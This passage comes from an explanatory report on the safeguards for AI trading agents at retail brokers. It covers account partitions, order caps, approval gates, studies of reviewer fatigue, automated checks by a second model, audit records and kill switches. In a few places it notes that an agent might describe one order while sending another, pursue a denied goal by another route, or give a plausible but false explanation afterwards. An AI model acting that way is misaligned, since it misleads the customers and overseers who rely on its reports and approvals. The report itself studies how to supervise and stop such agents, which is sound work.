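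Finally, Interactive Brokers slows the orders that agents submit. It doesn't say by how much, so customers can't work out how many trades a malfunctioning agent could make before they noticed. The delay may help more against a runaway loop than against a single bad order, which is just as harmful when delayed.

These restrictions still allow fairly complicated strategies. One of Interactive Brokers' sample instructions is to sell weekly call options every Monday against blocks of 100 shares the client already owns. Shares can't be moved into the partition, so the agent would first have to buy 100 there, which would cost $1,280 for Ford. Availability also varies by country. According to Interactive Brokers' *AI-Powered Portfolio Analysis & Trading Tools*, UK clients can't currently sign up for autonomous trading.

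### The same limits at Robinhood, eToro and Webull

| | Where the agent trades | What it can trade | Published limits on orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive Brokers | A cash-funded partition | Stocks and stock options, without margin or short selling | Slower order submission, with no figure |
| Robinhood | A separately funded account | Long share positions, options and crypto, but no multi-leg options | No caps on order size |
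| eToro | A separate portfolio that the customer's money copies | Shares, funds and crypto; the order format has fields for leverage and short positions | 20 trade requests a minute |
| Webull, local server | The customer's main account | Stocks, funds, options, futures, crypto and event contracts | By default, $10,000 and 1,000 shares per order |

Robinhood relies mostly on the account balance to limit what an agent can do. It has no equivalent of Webull's whitelist or order cap, so an agent with $5,000 can put all of it into one volatile stock in a single order. Finder, a financial comparison site, reports that agents on Robinhood can now trade options and crypto as well as shares. They can't transfer crypto out, lend it or stake it (lock it up to earn rewards).

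Some Robinhood agent accounts may allow borrowing. In its agreement with employee testers, Robinhood provided for agent accounts opened on margin and warned that losses could exceed the initial investment. Customers' terms may differ. Customers can find out whether an account allows borrowing by checking its type before funding it.

eToro's design is less direct. Each agent portfolio starts with $10,000 of virtual money, which the agent trades, and the customer's real money copies those trades in proportion. A customer who invests $2,000 gets a fifth of every position. If the agent buys $1,000 of Ford in the portfolio, the customer gets $200 of it.

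This makes a unit error possible. A customer who has invested $500 holds one-twentieth of each position, so an order with the amount set to 200 buys only $10 of Ford. eToro tells agents to refuse dollar amounts for individual positions and ask for percentages instead, and never to show customers the virtual balance. Using percentages avoids the error, but hiding the balance may make it harder for a customer to diagnose if it happens anyway.

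The separation at eToro also depends on which key the customer gives the agent. eToro prefers a key made for the agent portfolio, but its instructions let the agent ask for a main-account key that can write to the real account. The agent needs that key to create a new portfolio, but if it keeps the key, it may be able to act outside the portfolio. A customer could create the portfolio, switch the agent to the narrower key and cancel the main-account key.

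Webull instead caps each order, by default at $10,000 and 1,000 shares, and has no separate account for its local server. With Ford at $12.80, 1,000 shares would cost $12,800, so the dollar cap applies first. For stocks below $10, the share cap applies first. Neither cap would stop an agent from buying $2,000 of Ford when the customer asked for $200, or from spending $45,000 in five orders of $9,000. tastytrade's default cap is higher, at $50,000 of buying power per order. Customers can lower these defaults, and a cap of $300 would give far more protection to someone who usually spends $200 at a time.

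Size caps also don't apply to cancellations, even when the canceled order was meant to limit a loss. At tastytrade, cancellations take effect on the first call, without the preview that purchases require.

### What a separate balance protects

If an agent's account holds only cash and fully paid-for shares, its trading losses can't exceed the amount in the account, even if every share becomes worthless. The money in the customer's other accounts isn't at risk, provided the agent can't reach it and the customer doesn't refill the agent's account. A customer who starts with $500 and adds another $500 five times has put $3,000 at risk.

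An agent can lose most of the money in its account by trading too often, even if it never picks a bad stock. On each round trip, a purchase followed by a sale, the customer pays the spread, which is the gap between the price at which they can buy and the lower price at which they can sell. This is true even when the broker charges no commission. A large or badly timed order can cost more than the quoted spread.

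Suppose each round trip uses the whole balance and costs a share s of it, and the stock's price doesn't otherwise change. After one round trip the account holds F(1−s), after two it holds F(1−s)², and after n it holds F(1−s)ⁿ. The loss is therefore:

F × (1 − (1−s)ⁿ)

An account that starts with $5,000 and trades its full balance each time loses about $907 over 100 round trips if each one costs 0.2%. The figures below are illustrative and exclude gains or losses from price movements.

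| Cost per round trip | Loss after 20 | Loss after 100 | Loss after 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | $50 | $244 | $1,106 |
| 0.2% | $196 | $907 | $3,162 |
| 1% | $910 | $3,170 | $4,967 |

A one-cent spread on a $12.80 share is about 0.08%, so Ford would be near the top of the table. Options can cost much more to trade. If an agent buys an option at $0.44 and can sell it only at $0.40, it loses 9% on the round trip. Ten such round trips, each using the whole balance, would turn $5,000 into about $1,930.

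Rate limits do little to prevent this unless they are very strict. A hundred round trips take 200 orders, which eToro's limit of 20 requests a minute would allow in ten minutes. The settlement rules for ordinary US cash accounts slow trading more. Money from a share sale arrives the next business day, and brokers restrict trading with it before then. An agent that used its full balance each time could make roughly one round trip a day, so 100 would take almost five months. Margin accounts generally remove that delay, even for customers who never borrow for longer than a day.

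Average trading at Robinhood appears to be far below these levels. Finder puts the total volume in agent accounts at more than $1.6 billion, compared with the roughly $250 million they held in October. That volume is equivalent to buying and selling the entire October balance about three times since May. The accounts held less money earlier in the year, so the true turnover was higher, and the average is a poor guide to the few customers whose agents trade constantly.

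Taxes can also raise a customer's total cost above F. Suppose an agent in the United States turns $5,000 into $8,000 by selling shares at a profit in December, then loses everything in January. The customer owes tax on the $3,000 gain for the first year and can't carry the January loss back to cancel it. At a 22% rate, the tax is $660, which the customer has to pay from other money because the agent account is empty, bringing the total cost to $5,660.

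The agent's trades can also affect the tax on the customer's other accounts. If the agent sells Ford shares at a loss and the customer buys Ford shares in another account within 30 days, US wash-sale rules generally prevent the customer from deducting that loss right away. If the other account is a retirement account, the customer may lose the deduction permanently.

### Which options keep the loss within the balance

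A call option gives its buyer the right to buy shares, usually 100, at a fixed price, and a put option gives its buyer the right to sell them at a fixed price. The buyer pays the seller a premium. In return, the seller must trade at that price if the buyer uses the option, which can cost the seller much more than the premium. The examples below use Ford at $12.80, invented premiums and a put with a fixed price of $12.

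| Position | Money involved | Largest possible loss | Within the account's balance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought call | $40 premium paid | $40 | Yes |
| Covered call: own 100 shares and sell a call on them | $1,280 paid, $30 received | $1,250 | Yes |
| Cash-secured put: sell a put and set aside the full price | $1,200 set aside, $35 received | $1,165 | Yes |
| Put sold on margin | Perhaps $300 of collateral, $35 received | $1,165 | Only if the account holds enough other money |
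| Call sold without owning the shares | Collateral that can grow | No maximum | No |

A broker's label for a strategy may not show whether an account can cover the loss. FX News Group's *Interactive Brokers adds two levels of options trading permissions* describes four levels of permission, the third of which covers strategies with a limited maximum loss, including sold puts. The loss on the Ford put is limited because a share can't fall below zero, but the maximum loss of $1,165 is more than twice the balance of a $500 account.

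A spread combines a bought option with a sold one, and in theory its maximum loss is fixed. But the buyer of the sold option may exercise it early, leaving the account holding or owing 100 shares until someone unwinds the position. Robinhood's ban on multi-leg options keeps agents from placing spreads as a single order. Even a bought call can cause a problem at expiry, because exercising it means paying for 100 shares. If the customer can't afford them, brokers commonly close the position first.

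The AI Partition's ban on margin should rule out the last two rows of the table. Interactive Brokers doesn't publicly list the option strategies it permits there, so the limit on losses depends on how it applies that ban. Webull's connection also gives access to futures, which require only a deposit and can lose more than that deposit. A customer who wants to keep losses within the account balance would have to exclude futures.

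### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

Knight Capital was one of the largest traders of US shares when its order system malfunctioned on August 1, 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission described the failure in its 2013 order against the firm. Knight's software was conventional code that followed fixed rules, and several of its limits were in the wrong place.

Knight used software called SMARS to split customers' large orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. Knight was updating SMARS for a new trading program at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code reused a flag (a marker in each order) that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it.

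Power Peg originally counted the shares it had bought or sold and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting code to another part of SMARS and didn't retest Power Peg. In July 2012, a technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to do so.

When trading opened on August 1, orders with the reused flag activated Power Peg on the eighth server. It kept sending small orders to the market because it no longer detected when an order had been filled. While handling 212 customer orders, SMARS made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks over about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with unwanted holdings worth about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and short positions of about $3.15 billion in 74 others. Closing these positions cost Knight more than $460 million.

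Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg, but Knight hadn't designed those messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. During the malfunction, employees tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, but those servers then activated Power Peg as well.

Knight had set a $2 million limit on total positions in the account that collected the unwanted trades, but it hadn't connected that limit to the system that sent orders. The account exceeded the limit by billions of dollars while the orders continued. Other controls checked customers' orders before they reached SMARS, and the 212 original orders looked normal at that point. No control compared the orders leaving SMARS with those that had entered it.

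An agent platform can repeat this mistake on a smaller scale. It might check that the model's proposed order is for $200, then pass it to code that handles retries. If a bug there sends the order five times, the customer buys $1,000 of Ford even though the check was correct. A check has to come after the last software that can create or change an order, which usually means at the broker.

### The checks that brokers must run

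The SEC charged Knight under Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, and Knight agreed to pay $12 million. It was the first case under the rule, which the SEC had adopted in 2010. The rule covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers access to one. Before an order reaches the market, their systems have to:

- reject it if it would take the customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital threshold;
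- reject it if its price or size is outside set bounds, alone or together with other orders over a short period, or if it appears to be a duplicate;
- block it if it fails a legal requirement that applies before the order is entered, or if the customer isn't allowed to trade that security;
- accept orders only from people and accounts the broker has authorized.

The broker must keep these controls under its direct and exclusive control, with limited exceptions, and review them at least once a year. It can't rely solely on a customer's assurance that the customer's agent platform has already checked an order.

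The SEC wrote the rule after some brokers let customers send unchecked orders to exchanges under the broker's name. Because the broker is responsible for completing those trades, a large customer's faulty program could bankrupt the broker within minutes and cause further losses for the firms on the other side. It could also disrupt prices for everyone else. The thresholds protect against such losses, so they reflect the broker's capital, the customer's credit and the range of orders plausible in the market.

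The rule covers some agent errors. If an agent misplaces a decimal point and offers $128 for a Ford share trading at $12.80, a price check should reject the order. If it sends the same order 50 times in a second, a check for duplicates would probably catch the repeats. Two identical $200 orders ten seconds apart are harder to catch, because customers sometimes buy the same stock twice. The rule leaves the broker to choose reasonable settings, and tight limits would block legitimate trades.

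If an agent places a single $2,000 order for Ford stock when the customer wanted $200, the order is likely to pass every check. The account has the money, the price is normal, the stock is permitted, the order is far too small to endanger the broker or the market, and many customers buy that much Ford on purpose. When the agent runs on the customer's own software, the broker receives only the order and can't compare it with the customer's instruction.

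## Human approval before an order is executed

An approval gate holds an order until the customer accepts, edits or refuses it. This gives the customer a chance to catch the $2,000 Ford order, which a broker's checks would miss, before it reaches the market.

### Pausing and resuming a run

When the model calls `place_equity_order`, the platform's code identifies it as a tool that needs approval and stops the loop. It saves the conversation, the pending call and the call's identifier, then notifies the customer. Nothing has to keep running while the customer decides, because the platform sends the model the full history with every request and can resume from the saved copy a minute or a day later.

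If the customer accepts, the platform should send the saved call to the broker. Regenerating the call with the model could produce an order that the customer never saw. If the customer changes the amount from $200 to $150, the platform sends the edited order and passes the change to the model. Without that update, the agent might report a $200 purchase or plan its next trade using the wrong balance.

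If the customer refuses, the refusal goes back to the model as the result of its call, and the model chooses what to do next. It might propose a fund that holds car makers instead. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners grant permissions to agents, raises the question of what "deny" means when an agent can find another way to pursue the same goal. The approval step can reduce this ambiguity by letting the customer choose between rejecting the order and ending the task.

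With Interactive Brokers' review tab, the agent's run doesn't have to wait for the client's decision. The client can reject a drafted order there or open it as an ordinary order ticket, edit it and submit it. The agent has to check the account's orders later to find out what the client decided.

### What the customer needs to see

A prompt that reads "Allow place_equity_order?" is nearly useless. To judge the Ford order, the customer needs roughly the following:

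| On the screen | For the Ford order | A mistake it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| The original request | "Buy $200 of Ford stock" | An order that doesn't match the request |
| Company and ticker | Ford Motor Company (F) | The wrong company |
| Side and size | Buy $200, about 15.625 shares | An extra zero, or a sale |
| Account and cash | Agent account, $500 before the order | Spending money meant for something else |
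| Order type and quote | Market order; $12.80 at 10:02 | An old price |
| Related orders | $200 of Ford bought at 9:58 | A duplicate |

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured how much such details help. They asked 80 volunteers to review 12 actions each, half of which broke rules the user had set. The tasks involved email, documents and purchasing. Each volunteer used one of four screens:

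| Screen | Forbidden actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's rules and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the action's combined effect | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing people more information. The advantage of the last screen over the log could be due to chance, since the 95% interval ran from about 20 percentage points better to 4 points worse. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the forbidden actions.

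The last screen is meant to catch actions that look acceptable alone but not when combined with earlier ones. Suppose a customer has told the agent to hold no more than $300 in car makers, and the account already contains $250 of General Motors. A $200 Ford order looks fine by itself but would exceed the limit. Showing the line "After this order you will hold $450 in car makers" makes the problem much easier to spot.

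Hossain and colleagues also recommend taking the order details from the system's own record of the call and checking them again if anything changes after the review. An agent's description of its order can be wrong, and a manipulated agent could describe one order and send another.

An approval screen can describe an order accurately even when the trade is a bad idea. Inskip asked Claude to draft an options trade that would profit if an oil fund rose from about $128 to $140 within two weeks. Claude chose the later of two expiration dates, partly because it offered "an extra week of time for the same cost." But if the fund had reached $140 just before the earlier date, Claude's position would have been worth about $6.30 a share, compared with $8.30 for the alternative. Inskip, who has 15 years of experience in brokerage and trading strategy, found the mistake in Claude's explanation, but someone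 new to options would probably have approved the trade.

### If the price moves while the order waits

If the agent drafts the Ford order at $12.80 and the customer opens it three hours later, when Ford is at $13.40, a $200 market order would buy about 14.93 shares instead of 15.63. An order for 15 whole shares would cost $201 instead of $192, which is more than the $200 the customer wanted to spend. A limit order at $12.85 wouldn't fill unless the price came back down. Orders generally guarantee a fill or a price but not both, according to the disclosures in Praissman's *How to Connect Claude AI and ChatGPT to Your IBKR Account* (2026).

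The platform can fetch a new quote when the customer opens the order, and ask for approval again if the price changes by more than, say, 1% before the order goes out. It can also make drafts expire. Inskip found that Interactive Brokers keeps a draft for seven days, which is a long time for a trade based on the morning's news. If the agent proposed buying Ford because the market seemed to have overreacted to a recall, that reason may no longer hold a few days later, even if the price is the same. But if the deadline is very short, a customer in a meeting would miss the trade or approve it in a hurry.

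### Which software enforces the approval

An agent may be able to get around an approval step, depending on where it sits. In early November 2026, the main arrangements were:

| What enforces approval | Examples | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The broker's system | Interactive Brokers' standard connection, TradeStation, Webull's hosted server, Robinhood with trade approvals on | The customer approves a bad order |
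| The agent application | Claude Desktop's setting for each tool | Another application connected to the account may not ask |
| The model's instructions | eToro's file of directions for agents, external agents at Robinhood with trade approvals off | The model forgets, misreads or ignores the instruction |

Approval requirements can vary within one broker. Since September 29, Webull's hosted server has held each order until the customer confirms it in Webull, but agents that use Webull's local server can still trade directly. At Public, customers of the Agentic Brokerage service approve a strategy once. Inskip reports that Public then trades without alerting them first or waiting for confirmation.

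Approval in the agent application also depends on a company other than the broker. According to an October 22 update in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an automated check would by default replace requests for the user's approval in new sessions of most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. A customer who relied on those requests to review trades should check that the order tool still requires approval, or turn on approval at the broker.

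### Robinhood's defaults from May to November

Robinhood's rules differ for its own agents and for external agents that customers connect, and both changed during 2026.

| Date | External agents | Robinhood's own agents |
|---|---|---|
| May 27 | Preview orders with the customer "when appropriate" | Not yet available |
| August 3 | Can trade without confirmation if the customer has told them not to ask | Not yet available to customers |
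| September 29 | No new default announced | Approval on by default |
| November 2 | Approval off by default; the setting hasn't reached every customer | Approval on by default |

At the May launch, Robinhood let customers require approval for every credit card purchase but promised only previews for trades. In its June tool list, it didn't say that an agent had to simulate an order before placing it. In August, Robinhood still said that whether an external agent needed approval for a trade depended on what the customer had told it. The approval requirement was therefore an instruction to the model, with the same weaknesses as any other instruction.

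Accounts of the September launch also differ. Roberts described confirmation as something users could opt for, while Robinhood says on its product page that approvals are "turned on by default". By November, Inskip and Finder reported that approvals were on by default for the built-in agents and still rolling out for external ones. With the setting on, an external agent proposes trades and the customer places them in the Robinhood app. Robinhood says certain trades may need approval even with the setting off.

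Turning approval off also removes information the customer would otherwise see. Robinhood warned employee testers in their agreement that they might not see the quotes and disclosures that normally appear when a person places a trade. The same would be true of any customer who isn't looking at a screen when the order goes out.

Interactive Brokers has the stricter default of the two companies, because its clients must approve each order unless they qualify for autonomous trading in the AI Partition.

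### What ten approved trades show

To qualify, a client has to complete at least ten trades of $100 or more over two weeks in Review & Approve mode, in which they approve and submit each order the agent drafts. Joint, retirement and adviser-managed accounts aren't eligible.

A user can learn little about an agent's error rate from ten trades. If each order is wrong with probability e, and the errors are independent, the chance of ten correct orders is (1 − e)¹⁰. That is about 90% for an agent with a 1% error rate, 60% for one with a 5% error rate, and 6% for one that gets a quarter of its orders wrong.

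Interactive Brokers' published condition counts completed trades, so it is a weaker test than ten correct orders in a row. A client who rejected 30 drafts and accepted ten would meet it, as would a client who corrected every draft before submitting it. The condition also doesn't require the ten trades to use the same model or strategy that the client will use afterward. Ten $100 purchases of shares in large companies provide very little evidence of how an agent will handle weekly options.

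The trades provide somewhat more information about the customer, who has at least found the review screen and seen how the agent turns requests into orders. But ten quick approvals count as much as ten careful reviews. Interactive Brokers plans to offer an eligibility test as an alternative. Depending on its questions, the test could be better evidence that the customer understands the risks, but it would provide no evidence about the agent. The broker could learn more about both by recording how often customers edit or reject draft orders, and why.

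### How carefully people review

The largest body of data on approval comes from programming. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the rate alone doesn't show that users are careless.

Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each tester's coding session, it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This decline is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as requests accumulate.

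An automated check by another model blocked 89.0% of the same commands. The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so using both would have raised the detection rate to 89.6%. People who review this inattentively therefore add almost nothing to a good automated check.

Anthropic published these results to support making the automated check the default, and the testers weren't protecting their own projects. A customer may check an order more carefully because their own money is at stake, and "$2,000" is easier to judge than a long computer command. Earlier research partly supports this. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, and four that didn't. All four used experts doing tasks that suited their work. Five of the nine used paid online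 workers with no stake in the task or knowledge of it.

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 1,592 members of the public rejected correct AI advice more often than they followed incorrect advice, which they did in 9% of trials. However, they made their own judgment before receiving the AI's, while a customer approving an order usually sees the agent's proposal first. For a large trade, a platform could ask the customer to type the amount they expect before showing the agent's figure.

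The effort required to correct a mistake also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checking an AI's suggested labels were less likely to fix wrong ones when doing so took extra work. If accepting a Ford order takes one tap and changing the amount takes six, some customers will accept an amount they would otherwise have changed.

Fatigue can lead people to stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the approval prompt didn't explain what the action would do (some involved both). Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* said they gave up on reviews because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. Repeated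 approval may therefore mean that someone wants to get on with their work, which is another reason not to treat ten approved trades as a sign of trust in the agent.

An Interactive Brokers customer who was using Claude to set up a portfolio of 42 stocks asked for one button to submit all the AI's trades, in a comment under Praissman's *Talk to Your Portfolio* (2026). A single approval might be reasonable in that case if the screen showed the total cost and flagged any stock or amount that differed from the plan.

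### How many bad orders get through

If an agent proposes n orders, each is wrong with probability e, and the reviewer catches a share d of the wrong ones, the expected number of bad orders that go through is:

n × e × (1 − d)

For 50 orders with a 1% error rate, the result depends heavily on the reviewer:

| Reviewer | Share of bad orders caught | Expected bad orders executed |
|---|---|---|
| Careful (assumed) | 90% | 0.05 |
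| Volunteers with the best screen in Hossain and colleagues | 76% | 0.12 |
| Volunteers with a short description | 45% | 0.28 |
| Hurried (assumed) | 30% | 0.35 |
| Anthropic's testers | 14% | 0.43 |
| None | 0% | 0.50 |

A careful reviewer would let through about one bad order in every 20 batches of 50 orders, and a hurried reviewer about one in every three batches. These estimates use error rates measured in other kinds of work, so they are only a rough guide to how traders would perform. The formula also gives a $10 mistake the same weight as a $2,000 one.

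Reviewers also refuse some good orders. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers refused 14% of legitimate actions when using the best screen. At that rate, a customer reviewing the 50 orders would refuse about seven good ones and catch an average of 0.38 bad ones. Real customers would probably refuse fewer good orders, because half the actions in the experiment broke the rules and most of an agent's orders won't. A mistaken refusal also does little harm if the customer can ask again, though the price may have changed by then.

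### Trading without review, or reviewing only the riskier orders

The case for removing approval is strongest when nobody is available to give it. Robinhood's planned Loops feature would let an agent run a strategy overnight while the customer sleeps. During the day, an order to sell Ford after sudden bad news may be much less useful if it waits an hour for approval. If customers approve nearly everything, the approval step mostly adds delay and may make them feel safer than they are.

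Some urgent trades, however, don't need an unsupervised agent. A customer can approve a stop order in the morning and let the broker's ordinary software watch the price until the close. For an overnight strategy, the customer could approve a specific plan, such as "buy up to $200 of Ford below $12 before tomorrow's open, and nothing else", and have software outside the model enforce it. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may be reading plans more carefully, but a plan also contains more to disagree with.

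Customers can also require approval only for orders above a risk threshold. An agent might buy up to $50 of an approved stock without asking but need approval to make a larger purchase, trade an option, buy an unapproved stock or cancel an order that limits a loss. As with a spending limit, the threshold has to apply to a running total.

Suppose an agent places 45 orders of $20 and five of $500, and 1% of each kind are wrong. A tired customer who reviews all 50 and catches 30% of the bad ones lets through an average of $23.80 in bad orders. If the customer reviews only the five large orders and catches 90% of the bad ones, that average falls to $11.50. But if the customer still catches only 30%, it rises to $26.50, because nobody checks the small orders. In this example, requiring approval only for large orders helps if the customer catches more than about 41% of the bad ones among them.

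Fewer approval requests don't guarantee better oversight. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group was asked to approve each action, and a second relied on automated review. A third set each category of action, such as spending money, to "allow", "ask" or "never".

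The rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to about 11, but the third group blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved every action. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. A person had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through. The experiment weakens the assumption that people will examine each request closely once there are fewer of them. It doesn't show that fewer requests made people less careful, because the groups' screens and procedures also differed in several ways.

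A second model could help decide which orders need a person's approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a check that reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. If a customer wrote "Buy $200 of Ford stock" and the agent tried to buy $2,000, a similar check on a trading platform could catch the mismatch and send the order to the customer for approval.

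That check missed 17% of a small set of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but treated weak evidence of the user's consent as enough. A similar check on a trading platform might treat "sort out my Ford position" as permission to sell all the shares. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to important systems themselves.

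## Monitoring an agent, stopping it and reversing its trades

If an agent buys $2,000 of Ford when the customer asked for $200, the broker's order history will show the purchase but not the reason for it. Finding the reason requires a record of the agent's whole run.

### What a useful record contains

The table shows such a record, with an invented cause for the error. The customer connected their own agent, so the broker and the AI application hold different parts of the record.

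| What to record | In this case | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's instruction | "Buy $200 of Ford stock" | The AI application |
| What the agent read | A quote of $12.80; a saved note that the customer "usually buys $2,000" | Both have the quote; only the AI application has the note |
| The tool call | `place_equity_order`: F, buy, 2000 | Both |
| What allowed the order | Approvals were off, and the account had enough cash | The broker |
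| The result | Order ORD-1001 bought 156.25 shares | Both |

Here the saved note explains the error, so the customer can correct the agent's memory before the agent repeats the mistake. Without the second row, the customer would know only that $200 had become $2,000.

Investigators need a record of what the agent did, because the agent's own explanation is text the model generates afterwards and may be plausible but false. The record has to be stored where the agent can't edit it, and it should name the model version, because the AI company may have replaced the model by the time anyone investigates.

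### Can Robinhood compare the instruction with the trade?

When Robinhood opened to outside agents in May, it said that if a trade or payment looked wrong, its support team could "review exactly what you asked the agent to do" and see what the agent had done. It also said in the same announcement that it doesn't supervise, monitor or audit those agents. The two statements are compatible, since a company can investigate a complaint without watching every trade. But an outside agent sends Robinhood only tool calls, and none of the ten tools on Robinhood's June list is for passing on the customer's request.

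For outside agents, Robinhood can establish what the agent did at Robinhood, but it depends on someone else to learn what the customer asked for. It could ask the customer for a copy of the conversation, though the customer might leave out an earlier message that changed its meaning. It could also ask the AI provider, which holds the data under its own terms. Adding a "customer's request" field to the order tool would be less reliable, because the model would fill it in and could repeat its mistake.

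Robinhood knows even less about card purchases, because the agent shops elsewhere. Robinhood might see a $25 charge from a pet shop without knowing that the customer wanted a durable toy.

Robinhood is much better placed to keep the promise for its built-in agents, since it logged prompts and outputs as well as trades when employees tested them. But it told the testers not to make formal complaints in the agent's chat, because the agent doesn't record or forward them. If a tester had complained there that the agent bought too much, Robinhood's staff might not have learned of the problem.

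Interactive Brokers makes no comparable promise, and says it doesn't review the output of any AI platform.

### From an alert to a closed position

Robinhood sends a push notification whenever an outside agent trades, and its app has a live feed of the agent's activity. Interactive Brokers also notifies clients when an agent's trades execute. These alerts arrive after the trade and help only if someone reads them. Robinhood warns that agents' strategies may be "difficult to monitor or stop in real time."

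Suppose a badly worded automation starts buying $200 of Ford stock every minute in a $5,000 account. The agent also has an unfilled limit order from the day before to buy 100 shares at $12.50. Ford trades at $12.80 until 10:40.

| Time | Event | Ford bought so far |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The agent makes its first purchase, and the broker sends an alert | $200 |
| 10:12 | The customer leaves a meeting and sees 13 alerts | $2,600 |
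| 10:14 | The customer disconnects the agent, just after another purchase | $3,000 |
| 10:40 | Ford falls to $12.50 and the old limit order fills | $4,250 |

The last purchase happened 26 minutes after the customer stopped the agent. Interactive Brokers states that revoking an agent's access doesn't automatically cancel pending or partly filled orders. Under Robinhood's agreement with its testers, disabling the agent prevented new instructions but didn't cancel or reverse any order Robinhood had already received. The broker checks the agent's permission when an order arrives, then holds the order in its own system, where it can be filled without the agent's connection.

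The customer should generally disconnect the agent first, because a connected agent could replace any order they cancel. Disconnecting it at the broker is safest. When a customer disconnects through Agentic Trading Lab, the platform deletes its stored tokens but revokes access at Robinhood only "where Robinhood supports it". If the broker still accepts a token, a copy held elsewhere could work. Interactive Brokers' clients can revoke access on the Manage Third-Party Consents page of its Client Portal.

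The next step is to cancel open orders, such as one to buy more Ford, though a stop order that limits the loss on shares the customer already owns may be worth keeping. Disconnecting the agent can itself remove protection. One of Interactive Brokers' sample instructions is to close any stock position that falls 15% below its purchase price. For Ford shares bought at $12.80, that means selling at $10.88. If the agent was watching the price itself, that monitoring stops when the customer disconnects it. A stop order at the broker would still work, though in an AI Partition it would expire at the end of the day.

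Timing can also prevent a cancellation. According to Robinhood's *Cancel or replace an order*, customers can't cancel fractional orders between 9:20 and 9:30 a.m. Eastern time, just before the market opens. If an agent places the $200 Ford order overnight and the customer notices at 9:22, the order will probably fill. If trading is halted, Robinhood doesn't process requests to cancel fractional orders until the halt ends, when any order already sent to a trading venue will execute. Even in normal trading, an order can fill before the cancellation request arrives, so the customer needs to check the order's final status.

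Closing the positions is a separate investment decision. In the example, the customer owns about 334 shares, which have lost roughly $70 at a price of $12.50 per share. They might sell everything, keep only the $200 of stock they wanted, or wait. If the agent has also sold a call option against 100 of the shares, the customer should buy back the option before selling those shares. Otherwise, if the broker allowed the sale, they would still owe shares under the call without owning any to cover it, and their potential loss would be unlimited.

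### Stops that don't wait for the model

A customer who types "stop" into the agent's chat relies on the model to read the message and act on it. The message reaches the model only with the next request, and the model then takes time to answer. Meanwhile, the platform may carry out several orders the model has already returned. The model might also interpret "stop" as an instruction to sell everything. A scheduled run in a separate conversation may never receive the message.

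Sultan Meghji, a former chief innovation officer at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a US bank regulator, told American Banker that an agent could take a bad action and then a thousand more in 20 seconds (*72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*). Retail brokers' rate limits and account balances would usually prevent a thousand trades, but an agent placing one $200 order a second would still spend $3,000 in 15 seconds.

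A kill switch avoids this delay because it blocks orders without the model's cooperation. The disconnect buttons at Robinhood and Interactive Brokers are kill switches in this sense, but a person has to notice the problem and use them. An automatic trigger removes that wait as well. In simplified form, it might look like this:

```
if purchases_last_hour >= 5 or account_value < 0.90 * value_at_open:
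    block_agent_orders()
    cancel_open_purchases()
    notify_customer()
```

In the Ford example, this code would have blocked the sixth purchase, at 10:05, and canceled the old limit order. The customer would have bought $1,000 of Ford instead of $4,250. The loss condition, which is meant for an agent that makes a few large, bad trades, wouldn't have helped because the account was down by only about 1.4%. Neither condition would catch a single order for $2,000 instead of $200.

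Automatic triggers also stop agents that are working properly. A 10% fall in the whole market would trip this one, perhaps just as the agent was about to sell. A $1,000 withdrawal from the account would count as a loss unless the code allowed for it. If a stock closes at $12.80 and opens at $9 after bad news, the trigger acts only after the loss. The code above does not sell existing shares, since an automatic sale could get a very poor price.

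Meghji recommends controlling a system in stages instead of with a single switch: slowing it down, restricting what it can do, requiring human approval, and only then stopping it completely. For a trading agent, that could mean limiting it to one order an hour, capping orders at $50, turning approvals on, and finally disconnecting it. He also considers knowing when to use the switch more important than having one, and says most institutions haven't defined what abnormal behavior looks like.

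Published designs for trading agents mostly lack these controls. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, Wang and Saxena (2026) examined 15 academic designs and found none that described a way to halt trading without waiting for the model. Seven had released code, and none of it enforced a stop-loss or a position limit outside the model. None of the seven could place real orders, so a developer would have to add an order system before using one and could add limits at the same time. Four of the seven releases also lacked a component that the paper or documentation described, and in one case it was the agent that managed risk.

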